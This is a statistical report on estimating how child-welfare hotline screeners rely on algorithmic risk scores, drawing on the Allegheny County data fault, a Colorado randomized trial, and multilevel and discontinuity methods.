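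*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies much the same arithmetic to earlier experiments in which some participants had AI advice and others had none. For each case, the analysis compares the shift in the advised group's decisions with the share of the unadvised group that disagreed with the AI. It sets the acceptance rate to zero if the advised group moved away from the advice, which pushes the average up. If advice had no effect, and chance moved the estimate up by 10 points in half the cases and down by 10 in the other half, setting the negative results to zero would give an average of 5 points rather than 0. The method also pools participants to get a rate for each case, so it can't measure how much any one participant relied on the advice.

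To estimate one screener's own reliance on the score, a hotline would have to show or hide it at random across her referrals, and she would need to handle an impractical number of them for a precise estimate. Suppose she screens in 61 percent of flagged referrals with the score and would screen in 55 percent without it. With 100 referrals in each group, the margin of error on the six-point difference is about 14 points. Cutting it to 5 points takes roughly 1,490 referrals in total, about as many as Cheng and Chouldechova counted for the whole Allegheny hotline in twenty months.

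Researchers can estimate an average effect for a whole agency, and *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) does so for a large Colorado county. The county's tool, like the second version of Allegheny's, predicted removal to foster care on a scale from 1 to 20. But high scores did not set a default decision, and staff did not have to consult the tool.

Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning. They read out the account of the allegation, looked up the score, and discussed the referral until they all agreed on whether to screen it in. Households were randomly assigned to have their scores displayed or not. Each household was meant to keep its assignment if it was reported again, because workers might otherwise have remembered a score from an earlier call. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022, and the analysis covers 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. When a score was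 available, teams wrote it in their notes at least 73 percent of the time.

Showing the score barely changed how many children the teams screened in. The average rate was 30 percent, and the estimated effect was 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1 points. Screen-ins did not rise among the highest-scoring children either. Someone who measured reliance by how far decisions moved toward the score would conclude that the workers had ignored it.

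The children's hospital records suggest the opposite. Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit often associated with maltreatment into an index of harm, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores the teams could see (p = 0.046). Dividing by the 73 percent of cases in which teams recorded a score gives a reduction of about 0.07 standard deviations from consulting it. Admissions with an injury fell by 21 percent, from an average of 0.166 per child, though the p-value of 0.068 makes this result less certain than the size of the drop suggests. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance but had not specified how they would combine them. The index result held under most of the other methods they tried.

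The researchers attribute the improvement to a change in which families the teams chose to investigate. Among children the teams screened out, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available, although this estimate is imprecise. Among children they screened in, investigators found injuries in 6 percent of cases without the score and about 5 percentage points more often with it. The teams appear to have closed some referrals they would otherwise have investigated, and investigated a similar number they would otherwise have closed.

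The score can change many decisions even if its average effect on the screen-in rate is zero. If teams screen in 30 percent of children both with and without the score, it may have changed no decisions, or it may have changed as many as 60 percent of them, by reversing every decision to screen in and an equal number of decisions to close. The screen-in rates alone can't narrow that range, but the hospital results, if they are right, make little or no change implausible.

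The teams' notes suggest how a score can influence a decision without pulling it toward the score. When teams had the score, their discussions were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about as much more likely to include words about timing or history, such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills think the score summed up the family's past, which freed workers to consider what had changed. A team that saw a high score might ask whether the current call added anything, decide that it didn't, and close the referral. The team would have relied on the score in the sense that it changed their decision, but this would violate the assumption that people only switch toward the score.

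*Better Together?* does not estimate differences between workers. About 170 people took part, they decided in teams, and the county did not assign them to teams at random. Each person helped decide an average of 83 of the referrals in the analysis, roughly half of them with a score, and always with several colleagues. Grimon and Mills compared larger and smaller teams but did not report effects for individual workers. They contrast their trial with Imai and colleagues' trial of a pretrial risk score, which evaluated a single judge. The average effect in that trial is the judge's own, but the trial cannot show how judges differ.

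The Colorado average could therefore combine opposite effects on individual screeners. Suppose ten screeners have equal caseloads and decide alone. The score leads five of them to screen in 10 percentage points more families, because they treat a high number as a warning, and the other five to screen in 10 points fewer, because they treat a low number as permission to close. The average effect is zero, even though the score changed every screener's decisions. Deciding in teams may reduce such differences, since an eager colleague and a skeptical one have to agree, but the trial can't show whether it did.

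### Asking people whether they trust the score

A questionnaire is far easier to run than an experiment, and researchers rarely leave it out. In Raees and Papangelis's review, researchers also asked for people's opinions in 20 of the 22 experiments that measured behavior. Researchers typically ask people how reliable the system seems or how willing they are to depend on it.

Such answers measure trust, but Raees and Papangelis conclude that they don't show whether people rely on advice appropriately. A screener may rate the tool highly because it usually agrees with her. Her rating then reflects a large q and is weak evidence about r.

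The Colorado teams' notes are better evidence than a survey answer of whether staff use a score at all, because they record what a team did on a particular morning. But a score written in the notes shows only that someone looked at it. The team could still have made the same decision without it.

Beliefs can still help explain behavior when a study measures both in the same people. In the pension experiment, Choi and colleagues asked participants how their own first portfolio compared with the AI's. Those who wrongly believed that theirs was better in every respect revised it as much as the others did, but made less of that revision in the direction of the AI's portfolio. A manager who looked only at the amount of revision would have missed this difference. However, participants answered the question after making their decision, so some may have adopted the belief to justify it.

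Questionnaires are most useful for learning things that decisions can't reveal, such as whether a screener feels pressure to follow the flag or thinks the score double-counts a family's history. They are less dependable for learning what influenced a screener's decisions. Some Colorado workers told Grimon and Mills that they had not consciously changed how they handled referrals without a score. Their handling may not have changed, but a worker who had absorbed the tool's way of ranking families over seventeen months could honestly say the same.

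## How can one screener's reliance be estimated from case records?

Most agencies will never run an experiment on their hotline, but for every referral they record the score shown, the decision, the date, and the names of the screener and supervisor. With enough of these records, an analyst can estimate how closely each screener's decisions follow the score. This estimate doesn't measure reliance directly, because a screener's decisions can match the score even if the screener didn't use it.

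### A threshold and a slope for each screener

Plot one screener's referrals with the shown score along the bottom and the share she screened in up the side, and the points will usually rise from left to right. A regression finds the straight line that fits them best:

Pr(Yᵢ = 1) = aⱼ + bⱼ(Sᵢ − 13)

The subscript i labels the referral and j the screener who took it. Yᵢ is 1 if the referral was screened in and 0 if not, and Sᵢ is the shown score. Subtracting 13, which is close to the average shown score at Allegheny, makes aⱼ the screener's chance of screening in a referral with a typical score. This chance is her threshold, and a higher value means she sends out investigators more readily. The slope bⱼ is her responsiveness to the score. If bⱼ is 0.02, her chance of screening in a referral is two percentage points higher for each extra point on the score.

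Dana and Ruth are two invented screeners. Dana screens in 61 percent of referrals at every score, so her a is 0.61 and her b is zero. Ruth has an a of 0.43 and a b of 0.03, so she screens in 19 percent of referrals that score 5 and 61 percent of those that score 19. They have the same concurrence rate on referrals scoring 19, although Ruth's screen-in rate rises steeply with the score and Dana's stays the same.

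Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, make a similar distinction for bail judges. In their model, each judge estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court or be rearrested, and releases everyone below a cut-off she sets. She may override the algorithm because she prefers a different release rate or because she ranks the defendants differently, and her override rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

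A straight line is only an approximation. Cheng and Chouldechova used one for Allegheny because screen-in rates mostly stayed between 20 and 80 percent and rose fairly evenly with the score, and their main results held up when they used a curve instead. For a screener who sends out investigators on 95 percent of referrals, the curve (a logistic regression) is safer, since a line could predict a screen-in probability above 100 percent. Her screen-in rate also can't rise much with the score, so a flat slope is weaker evidence about her reliance on it than about Dana's.

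The flag needs its own term. If staff treat a flagged referral differently from one that scores a point lower, a single line will absorb the jump and make the slope look too steep. A fuller model is

Pr(Yᵢ = 1) = aⱼ + bⱼ(Sᵢ − 13) + dⱼFᵢ + controls

where Fᵢ is 1 if the referral carries a flag and 0 otherwise, and dⱼ is the extra chance of screening in that goes with the flag. The controls are other things that affect the decision, such as the type of allegation, the children's ages, the month and the supervisor.

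Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, use "responsiveness" for a different quantity, the chance of switching toward a recommendation (earlier called r). Calculating r requires knowing the person's unaided decisions, whereas the slope bⱼ requires only the decisions on file, so bⱼ is easier to estimate but is weaker evidence of reliance.

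### Treating screeners as draws from one distribution

An analyst could fit a separate regression for each screener, but the estimates would be imprecise for anyone with few cases. Cheng and Chouldechova's counts work out to about 1,060 referrals per senior screener over three years, 610 per junior screener and 148 per temporary screener. If a temporary screener's true slope is 0.02, an estimate from 148 referrals could easily fall between 0.004 and 0.036. She might seem almost to ignore the score, or to respond nearly twice as steeply as she does. For a senior screener with the same slope, the range is about 0.014 to 0.026, and adding controls widens both ranges.

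Fitting one line to the whole staff avoids the noise but hides the differences. Cheng and Chouldechova took a middle course and gave each of the three groups its own line. A multilevel model, also called a hierarchical model, goes down to the individual without treating each person in isolation. It adds two equations:

aⱼ = a + uⱼ

bⱼ = b + vⱼ

The plain a and b are averages for the whole staff, while uⱼ and vⱼ are one screener's departures from them. The model treats these departures as draws from a common distribution, usually a bell curve centered on zero, and estimates how wide it is. The flag effect dⱼ can be handled in the same way. Each quantity answers a different question:

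| Quantity | What an agency can learn from it |
|---|---|
| aⱼ | How readily this screener sends a typical referral for investigation |
| bⱼ | How steeply her decisions rise with the score |
| dⱼ | How much more often she screens in when there is a flag, beyond what the slope predicts |
| Standard deviation of the aⱼ | How much staff differ in general readiness |
| Standard deviation of the bⱼ | How much staff differ in responsiveness |
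| Correlation between aⱼ and bⱼ | Whether the readiest screeners follow the score more closely or less |

In *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions*, Williams and Kolter (2021) fitted a hierarchical model to more than 50,000 court cases from Allegheny and Philadelphia counties. They modeled each decision as a judge weighing the harm of imposing cash bail against the harm of a missed court date.

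Ten screeners can be treated as random draws for estimation even when they are the entire staff and nobody sampled them. Walters (2024), in *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics*, discusses the same issue for schools, where a district's list is equally complete. He explains that estimates using information about the whole group have a smaller total error than estimates made for each unit alone, and that under fairly general conditions this holds even if the units are not random draws.

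### How much of the spread is luck?

If a screener's long-run concurrence rate is 61 percent, the share of flagged referrals they screen in will still vary by chance from batch to batch. The standard error of a rate p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 61 percent and 40 cases, it is 0.077, and about 95 percent of such batches would give a rate within two standard errors, or roughly 46 to 76 percent. With 400 cases, the range narrows to 56 to 66 percent.

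An analyst can also use this formula to subtract the part of a team's spread that is due to luck. Suppose each screener has handled 40 flagged referrals and their observed rates have a standard deviation of 0.12, which is a variance of 0.0144. Luck accounts for about 0.0059 of that variance (0.077 squared), which leaves 0.0085 for real differences between screeners. The real differences therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.09, about a quarter less than the observed 0.12.

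The same figures can improve the estimate for each person. Someone with an observed rate of 85 percent is probably above average and has probably also been lucky, in the sense that her batch happened to contain more referrals she was inclined to screen in. Her best estimate is therefore a weighted average of her own rate and the team's:

estimate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × team rate

The weight w is the real variance divided by the total variance, which here is 0.0085/0.0144, or 0.59. Her estimate is 0.59 × 85 + 0.41 × 61, or about 75 percent. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. A multilevel model applies it automatically to slopes as well as rates.

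In the table, the real standard deviation stays at 0.09 and only the number of cases changes. About 10 percent of referrals were flagged in the twenty months that Cheng and Chouldechova could check. If that share held throughout the three years they studied, an average temporary screener would have had about 15 flagged referrals and an average senior screener about 110.

| Flagged referrals per screener | 95% range for a true rate of 61% | Estimate for someone observed at 85% |
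|---|---|---|
| 15 | 36% to 86% | 69% |
| 40 | 46% to 76% | 75% |
| 110 | 52% to 70% | 80% |
| 400 | 56% to 66% | 83% |

Shrinkage reduces the average error across a team but can be unfair to unusual people. With 40 cases each, a screener whose true rate is 95 percent would receive an estimate of about 81 percent on average, which would hide most of her difference from the team. Walters notes that someone interested in one unit might reasonably prefer the raw estimate. A manager about to speak to one employee should at least look at the employee's raw rate and its margin of error alongside the shrunken estimate.

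The simple formula also assumes that people's rates are unrelated to how many cases they handle. That is doubtful at Allegheny, where senior screeners take the most calls and also screen in the largest share. Shrinking a temporary screener's estimate toward an average that includes senior screeners would probably make it too high. The average for temporary staff would be a better target, although it is less certain.

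Shrunken estimates also cause problems in later analyses. Suppose an agency wants to know whether staff who respond more steeply to the score stay longer in the job. If it uses raw slopes as the predictor, noise will make the relationship look weaker than it is. With a w of 0.59, the estimated coefficient would be only 59 percent of its true size. Analysts often use shrunken slopes to correct this, but *Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct* (2025) argues that doing so requires stronger conditions than the classical correction for measurement error does, and recommends the classical correction.

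Even large caseloads may be too small to answer questions about individuals. Angelova and colleagues had about 610 cases per judge, but still found most of their estimates of individual performance too imprecise to be reliable. They reported shares of judges instead.

### Followers and rejecters, or a continuum?

Screeners may fall into two camps, with some following the score and others rejecting it, or they may lie on a continuum, with most somewhere in the middle. To compare these possibilities, an analyst fits the multilevel model, in which differences between screeners follow a bell curve, and a second model in which every screener belongs to one of two classes, each with its own threshold, slope and flag effect. The better model predicts referrals left out of the fitting more accurately. A third model, with two classes and some variation within each, is also worth trying.

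With few cases per person, this test can go wrong in either direction. Suppose 49 temporary screeners all have a true concurrence rate of 61 percent and each has handled five flagged referrals. By chance, about four will have screened in all five, and about four others will have screened in one or none. A manager would mistake the first group for followers of the score and the second for rejecters, even though all 49 have the same true rate.

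Small samples can just as easily hide real types of screener. Suppose half of a team has a true rate of 68 percent and the other half 54 percent, and each screener has 40 flagged referrals. Sampling noise would blur the two groups together, and the observed rates would form a single hump around 61 percent. With 400 flagged referrals per screener, the rates would form two clear clusters.

Plotting the shrunken estimates does not solve this. Walters points out that raw estimates spread too widely and shrunken ones too narrowly. In the example with 40 cases, the standard deviation is 0.12 for the raw rates, 0.09 for the true ones and only about 0.07 for the shrunken ones. Shrinkage that assumes a bell curve also pulls everyone toward the middle, so it would tend to close a real gap. Walters describes methods that estimate the shape of the true distribution without assuming a bell curve, but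 they need many units to work well. A hotline with ten regular screeners has only ten points, which can form clusters by chance even if each one is exact.

A small agency can run two checks. The first is to divide each screener's referrals at random into two halves and see whether the screeners with high rates in one half also have high rates in the other. If the differences between screeners are due to chance, the two sets of rates will be unrelated. The second is to simulate screeners whose reliance varies along a continuum, using the agency's real caseloads, and count how often the comparison still favors the two-class model. If it does in 30 simulations out of 100, the same result on the real data is weak evidence that the staff fall into two classes.

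The types should also be based on slopes and flag effects rather than concurrence rates, because using concurrence rates would misclassify a merely cautious screener as a follower.

### Responsiveness can change

Everything so far assumes that each screener's slope is constant, but Raji and Liu question this. Drawing on psychology, they propose that a person follows an algorithm more when more of her cases come with its advice, less when it labels many cases high-risk and she cannot act on them all, and less after she has seen it make mistakes. They simulated these patterns using data from a bail experiment and did not estimate them from judges' behavior, so the size of the changes in practice is unknown.

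If the number of flags affects how much a screener relies on the score, two screeners with the same disposition could have different slopes because one of them worked through a winter with an unusual number of flags. An analyst can let the slope vary by period, but each estimate will then be based on fewer cases.

Their argument also applies to experiments that hide the score at random. In the simplest version of their model, a judge ignores the advice until it comes with more than a certain share of her cases, and then always follows it. If that share were 60 percent, a trial that showed the score on half of the cases would detect no reliance, even though she would follow every score once the tool was in full use. Varying the share of cases with a score across participants would reveal this effect, but requires many more of them.

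### Who gets which calls?

Comparing two screeners' thresholds is fair only if they receive similar referrals. Allegheny supervisors told Cheng and Chouldechova that they sometimes assign more complex cases to more experienced screeners. This doesn't show up in the average displayed score, which was 13.3 for senior staff and 13.0 for each of the other two groups. But a case can be complex for reasons not reflected in the score, such as an evasive caller or conflicting accounts from two relatives.

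Suppose a senior screener receives more worrying referrals than her colleagues at every score, and the difference would make any screener ten percentage points more likely to screen a referral in. Her estimated threshold will be ten points too high, but her estimated slope will be unaffected. If supervisors give her the most worrying referrals only when the score is high, her estimated slope will also be too steep.

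The remedy is to compare cases that were assigned by chance. The bail court that Angelova and colleagues studied runs around the clock, with about 60 judges working in rotation, so the judge a defendant meets depends largely on when the police arrest him. Among defendants who arrived in the same shift and period, their observed characteristics did not predict which judge they got. A hotline that sends each call to the screener who has been free longest could make a similar comparison. The analyst would compare only screeners who worked the same shifts and leave out calls that a supervisor had redirected.

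Such comparisons require overlap in the calls that screeners handle. If one screener works only nights and another only days, the records can't separate their habits from the difference between night calls and day calls. Even assigning calls perfectly at random would only make the comparison between screeners fair. It could show that Ruth's screen-in rate rises more steeply with the score than Dana's, but that might be because Ruth reads the family's file more carefully, not because she relies more on the score.

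### Whose decision is it?

A regression on final decisions reflects the supervisor's judgment as well as the screener's. Suppose one screener recommends investigation for 90 percent of her flagged referrals and another for 40 percent, and supervisors overturn a quarter of the recommendations to investigate and a quarter of the recommendations not to. Then 70 percent of the first screener's flagged referrals are screened in (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25), compared with 45 percent of the second's. The 50-point gap between their recommendations shrinks to 25 points in the final decisions. If supervisors are stricter with one screener, the gap could shrink further or grow.

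Cheng and Chouldechova added a separate term for each supervisor, which removes the effect of some supervisors being readier than others to investigate. But if a screener and a supervisor work only with each other, the model cannot separate their effects.

A better remedy is to analyze the screener's recommendation. The software would have to save and timestamp it before the supervisor opens the referral, because a recommendation entered after the two have discussed the case is already a joint decision. Even then, a screener may recommend what she expects her supervisor to accept. This is especially likely when a referral is flagged, since she needs approval to close it. Her recommendation would still show how the flag affects her behavior, but it would be a poor guide to what she thinks of the family.

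### Tracking the score without using it

The hardest problem is that the screener and the model use many of the same records. Suppose Ruth never looks at the score, but she looks up each family's history and recommends an investigation more often when she finds earlier removals or a parent in jail. The model gives the same families high scores, so her slope will be positive, and perhaps steep, although she doesn't rely on the score.

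A trial with a bail judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows that this can happen in practice. The judge saw a risk score for even-numbered cases but not for odd-numbered ones. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that the judge made harsher decisions in cases with higher scores, but that providing the score had little effect on average. A regression on the cases with scores would have suggested that the judge was responding to them. Much of that pattern probably came from the judge's own reading of the same facts, but opposite changes could also have canceled out in the average, as in Colorado.

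Statistical controls can partly separate reliance on the score from other influences. In Cheng and Chouldechova's data, a senior screener was 1.8 percentage points more likely to screen in a case for each extra point of the score shown. The figure fell to 1.3 points after they controlled for the month and the supervisor, and to 0.8 when they added the allegations and the details of the people involved. So more than half of the original slope reflected other factors correlated with the score. The remaining 0.8 could reflect reliance, or records that the screener consulted and the researchers lacked, such as a parent's behavioral health history.

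The bail court was a better setting in this respect because Angelova and colleagues could control for most of what a judge knew. Judges there usually decided before the hearing, from a written report, and the researchers had copies of the reports. There is no comparable record of what a screener learns in a 20-minute phone call with a teacher.

For screeners who were there before the tool, an analyst can also score older referrals after the fact, as Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince did, and use those scores to estimate each screener's earlier slope. If a screener's slope was 0.015 then and is 0.020 now, the change of 0.005 is a better first estimate of the score's influence than the whole 0.020, though it would still include any other change in how she works. Allegheny's technical fault is similarly useful because it showed screeners scores that did not match the family's records.

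### Just above and just below the flag

A family's risk rises gradually with its score, but the flag appears only above a cut-off. Referrals just above and just below the cut-off should therefore have very similar predicted risks and look very similar to a screener who reads the same records. If she screens in far more of those just above it, the flag is the likely cause. Researchers call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. In the bail court, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the algorithm's recommendation changed from release to detention.

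The comparison works best with the model's unrounded estimate of risk, because each whole score on a 20-point scale covers many families, and those at 18 are at somewhat higher risk than those at 17. The comparison also requires that staff can't move a referral across the cut-off. If a screener could avoid a flag by leaving a relative off the form, the referrals on the two sides would no longer be alike. An unusually large number of cases just below the cut-off would be a warning sign of this.

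The estimate for one screener is rough. With 50 referrals on each side, the margin of error on her jump is about 19 percentage points, which is more than the whole drop in the bail court. The multilevel model can combine the screeners' estimates and estimate how much their jumps vary, but it would seldom justify a firm conclusion about any one screener.

The jump measures the effect of the flag, not the number. At Allegheny's cut-off, the number rises by only one point, from 17 to 18, but the default changes. A screener who never looks at the number but dislikes asking for approval would have a large jump. Another who weighs the number carefully on every call but gives no extra weight to the flag would have almost no jump, and would seem to ignore the tool if judged by the jump alone.

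Allegheny's first version allows an even cleaner comparison because it had two scores, and only the removal score could trigger the flag. A referral with a re-referral score of 19 displayed a 19 whether its removal score was 17 or 18, but only the 18 triggered the flag. Comparing such referrals holds the displayed number fixed and changes only whether the flag appears. The comparison is harder in the second version, which hid the number on flagged referrals, so a jump at the flag's threshold combines the effects of adding the flag and removing the number.

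Grimon and Mills point out that cut-off designs identify an effect only at the cut-off, while randomly displaying the score can reveal effects across the whole range of risk. A comparison at 18 would not detect a screener who treats a score of 4 as permission to close a referral. An analyst could make a second comparison at the cut-off for Allegheny's default to screen out. Between the two cut-offs no default changes, so the analyst can estimate only the slope from the records.

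## What do the Allegheny County records show about differences between screeners?

From August 2016 until February 2019, the Allegheny tool often showed staff a score that did not match the family's records, and staff did not know this. The fault later let researchers partly separate the influence of the score from that of the family's history. They have also used the hotline's records to compare experienced screeners with newer ones.

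### A fault that gave each referral two scores

When a screener requests a score, the tool looks up the family in the county's databases. Some lookups wrongly returned zero, so the model could treat a mother with four earlier referrals as having none. Screeners could still find the correct history if they opened the records themselves. Each referral from this period therefore has a shown score, which staff saw, and an assessed score, which the model would have given with correct inputs. A few mismatches arose because the county learned more about which adults were involved as a case developed, and the assessed score, calculated later, used the updated information.

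De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared both scores with what staff decided on 11,802 referrals. They left out referrals without a score and those on which staff had no choice. The same researchers later redid the work with regression models. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova's follow-up, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, covers 10,946 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017. The shown score was too low on 53 percent of them, too high on 24 percent and correct on the rest. Most errors were small, but even a small one could remove a flag:

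| | Staff saw a flag | Staff saw no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Correct inputs would have produced a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Correct inputs would not have produced a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

The tool failed to show 1,958 of 2,849 warranted flags, or 69 percent. The county's concurrence rate of 61 percent appears to count only the flags that staff saw, and the fault lasted for all of the two years that the rate covers. If the same share of flags went missing throughout, the rate leaves out about two of every three referrals that a working tool would have flagged.

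### Did staff follow the wrong scores?

Three invented families illustrate how the fault can reveal a screener's reliance on the score. The tool correctly shows 12 for the Allens and 17 for the Coles. It shows 12 for the Bakers when it should show 17, because the lookup missed an earlier removal. A screener who went only by the displayed score would treat the Bakers like the Allens, while one who ignored it and read the records would treat them like the Coles.

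On average, staff treated families like the Bakers much more like the Coles. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among referrals with a shown score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and around 30 percent of the others. They also found that, among all referrals that should have carried a flag, staff screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the shown removal score was more than 12 points too low.

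De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that staff caught many of the tool's mistakes. That may be right, but a screener who never looked at the score would have produced the same pattern, since a wrong score can't mislead someone who doesn't use it. To correct the score in the full sense, a screener would have to notice that it was low, give it some weight, and decide that the file outweighed it. The records show only that her decision agreed with the file.

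Some evidence suggests that the tool affected decisions. Before it arrived, staff screened in 58 percent of the referrals that the model would have flagged. Afterwards they screened in 71 percent, while the overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45 percent. But Fogliato and colleagues found that staff screened in referrals that warranted a flag at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared, so the flag can't explain most of the rise. They suggest that the scores shown without a flag were usually still high enough to serve as a warning, or that the tool had led staff to pay more attention to family history in general. The county also made screeners responsible for recommendations in the month the tool arrived, which may have contributed.

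Investigators' findings give some support to the staff's judgment. After a screen-in, the county decides whether to open a case and offer the family services. Among investigated families in the 11 to 15 band, it did so for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15 percent of the others. Investigators never see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly. But they can read the same family history as the screeners, and a long history may make them more willing to open a case. The outcomes also cover only families whom staff screened in, because nobody investigated the rest.

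The follow-up makes the comparison between the Bakers and the Coles more carefully, by comparing referrals with the same assessed score and adjusting for the month, the type of allegation and the call worker who handled the referral. If staff relied on the displayed score, they should have screened in fewer families whose displayed score was too low. Instead, those families had 1.7 times the odds of being screened in as families with a correct score. A low score is unlikely to have made staff more worried. Fogliato and colleagues point out that the fault did not affect families at random, and that the affected families were probably at higher risk in ways the assessed score missed. Once investigated, those families had 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened.

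That lack of randomness limits what the fault can show about reliance. The 12 on the screen may have made staff somewhat less worried about the Bakers, and something in the call may have made them somewhat more worried. The regression measures only the combined effect.

### The families flagged by mistake

Scores that were too high are a better test of over-reliance, because a screener who follows them sends an investigator to a family that may not need one. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that staff screened in 66 percent of all referrals where they saw a flag, and 57 percent of those flagged in error. Staff overrode the mistaken flags more often, which is reassuring, but the nine-point gap could easily be chance. The follow-up found only 41 mistaken flags in a similar set of referrals, and with so few cases the margin of error on a rate of 57 percent is about 15 points.

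The regression analysis in the follow-up points slightly the other way. Among referrals that did not warrant a flag, those flagged by mistake had about 2.4 times the odds of being screened in, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 71 percent. The p-value was 0.02, above the 0.01 threshold the researchers had set. Once investigated, the wrongly flagged families were also less likely to receive services or have a case reopened. Automation bias would produce this pattern of more investigations with less to find. Fogliato and colleagues describe this as a slight tendency and don't claim to have established it.

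The two results are compatible because they use different comparisons. Staff may have screened in mistakenly flagged families less often than correctly flagged ones, but more often than if those families had carried no flag. In that case, staff would have recognized some of the mistaken flags and followed others. Forty-one referrals are too few to draw a conclusion about the whole hotline, and they average less than one for each of the 76 people who screened calls there over a slightly later period.

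All of these rates are averages over staff. For example, staff screened in 60 percent of families whose shown score of 11 to 15 was too low. Every screener might have had a rate near 60 percent. But with equal caseloads, the average would be the same if half of the screeners screened in 90 percent of these families and the other half screened in 30 percent. Thirty percent is the rate for families whose score in that range was correct or too high, so the screeners with the lower rate would have missed the error entirely.

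### Estimates for seven call workers

An appendix to the follow-up contains separate estimates for seven anonymous call workers, each of whom handled at least 500 referrals before the tool arrived and at least 500 after. Fogliato and colleagues produced these estimates to check their main model. They refitted the model to one worker's referrals at a time, repeated this 100 times on resampled data, and plotted the results as dots on a chart.

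Three of the seven had decisions that already tracked the assessed score closely before the tool existed, and that link changed little afterwards. The researchers suggest that these workers had always leaned on the kind of records that the model uses. For the other four, the link grew stronger once the tool was in place. The flag appeared to affect people differently as well. It had a particularly large effect on one of the three whose link to the score had barely changed. She had rarely screened in such high-risk referrals before, so her response to the flag seems to have changed a great deal while her response to the rest of the scale did not. (The chart does not give the workers' sex.)

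Apart from the effect of the flag, the estimated change in how steeply decisions rose with risk was almost exactly zero for the staff as a whole. The chart suggests that the tool did change this slope for four of the seven screeners, which a reader would not learn from the main results.

These estimates are rough, and some of the differences on the chart will be noise. The staff-wide figure is not an average of the seven, because it also includes people who worked in only one of the two periods. The estimates use the assessed score because nobody can reconstruct what the faulty tool would have shown before it existed. A steeper slope therefore means that a worker's decisions came to follow the correct score more closely, though she often did not see that score. No published estimate shows how any individual Allegheny screener responded to the score on her own screen.

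### Senior, junior and temporary screeners

Cheng and Chouldechova used the score that screeners saw, and they compared groups of screeners. Their main analysis covers 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019, handled by 11 senior, 16 junior and 49 temporary screeners. Seniors had each worked on at least 300 referrals before the tool was introduced and at least 300 after, and juniors on at least 300 after. Everyone else counts as temporary, which would include any permanent employee who had joined too recently to reach 300.

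With the full set of controls, the chance of a screen-in rose with each extra point on the shown score, by about 0.8 percentage points for seniors, 1.1 for juniors and 0.7 for temporary staff. Between scores of 1 and 20, that adds up to about 15 percentage points for seniors and 21 for juniors.

Cheng and Chouldechova had expected seniors to rely on the score less than juniors or temporary staff, because seniors had learned to do the job without it. Juniors' slope is steeper than seniors', as expected, but temporary staff have about the same slope as seniors and a significantly flatter one than juniors. The size of the gap between juniors and seniors is uncertain, with an estimate of 0.31 points per score point and a 95 percent range from close to zero to about 0.6.

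A steeper slope doesn't mean that juniors screened in more of the high-scoring referrals. They started from a much lower base. In the regression, juniors are 9.95 points less likely than seniors to screen in a referral at a hypothetical score of zero, and they make up 0.31 points of that with each point on the score. At the top of the scale the difference is

−0.0995 + 0.0031 × 20 = −0.0375

so juniors are still 3.75 points less likely to screen in a referral that scores 20. The two lines would not meet until a score of 32. The same arithmetic gives the gaps at other scores, in percentage points:

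| Score shown | Juniors compared with seniors | Temporary staff compared with seniors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.6 | −3.3 |
| 10 | −6.9 | −3.9 |
| 18 | −4.4 | −4.4 |
| 20 | −3.8 | −4.6 |

The published figures don't give a margin of error for the gap at 20, and the true gap there could be zero. Juniors are also lower at 20 in a logistic regression.

Ranking staff by concurrence can misrepresent how closely they follow the score. Suppose seniors screen in 70 percent of a set of referrals that score 20. Juniors would screen in about 66 percent of them, so juniors would have the lower concurrence rate even though their decisions follow the score more closely. For otherwise similar referrals that score 1, seniors would screen in about 55 percent and juniors about 46 percent. If the tool recommended closing those referrals, juniors would have the higher concurrence rate. Allegheny published only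 the rate for flagged referrals, and an agency that used that rate to measure responsiveness to the score would rank the two groups in the wrong order.

Cheng and Chouldechova also analyzed 1,494 flagged referrals separately and found a difference in the same direction. When the score was correct, juniors' flagged referrals were about 11 percentage points less likely to be screened in than seniors', with a margin of error about as large. Temporary staff's referrals were screened in at the same rate as seniors'. The gap between juniors and seniors also reflects supervisors' decisions.

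The paper's summary describes juniors as "more likely to screen in a case than senior and temp screeners" given the same score and case details, which appears to contradict its own table. The table shows juniors ahead only of temporary staff, only at scores of about 18 and above, and by less than one point. The intended claim was probably that juniors' likelihood of screening in a case rises more steeply with the score, as the paper states elsewhere.

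### What else could explain the gap in slopes?

The repair of the fault in February 2019 may account for part of the difference between juniors and seniors. Cheng and Chouldechova analyzed referrals about Black and white children by period. With the same controls, the chance of a screen-in rose by 0.6 percentage points per score point while the fault was present and by 1.9 after the repair. Staff may have relied on the score more once it was accurate, although they had not known that it was wrong. A simpler explanation is that a correct score matches the records better, so it also better matches the decisions of someone who reads only the records. The second version of the tool had also arrived two months before the repair, with a new model and new defaults.

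Juniors joined during these three years, while seniors were there from the start, so juniors probably handled a larger share of their referrals after the repair. If every screener had the same slopes, 0.6 before the repair and 1.9 after, a group with half of its referrals after the repair would have an overall slope of roughly 1.2, and a group with a quarter would have roughly 0.9. That difference is as large as the one between juniors and seniors. The model's monthly controls do not remove it, because they let the general screen-in rate vary by month but not the slope. Separate slopes for each group before and after the repair would show how much of the difference between juniors and seniors remains, but the published tables do not give them.

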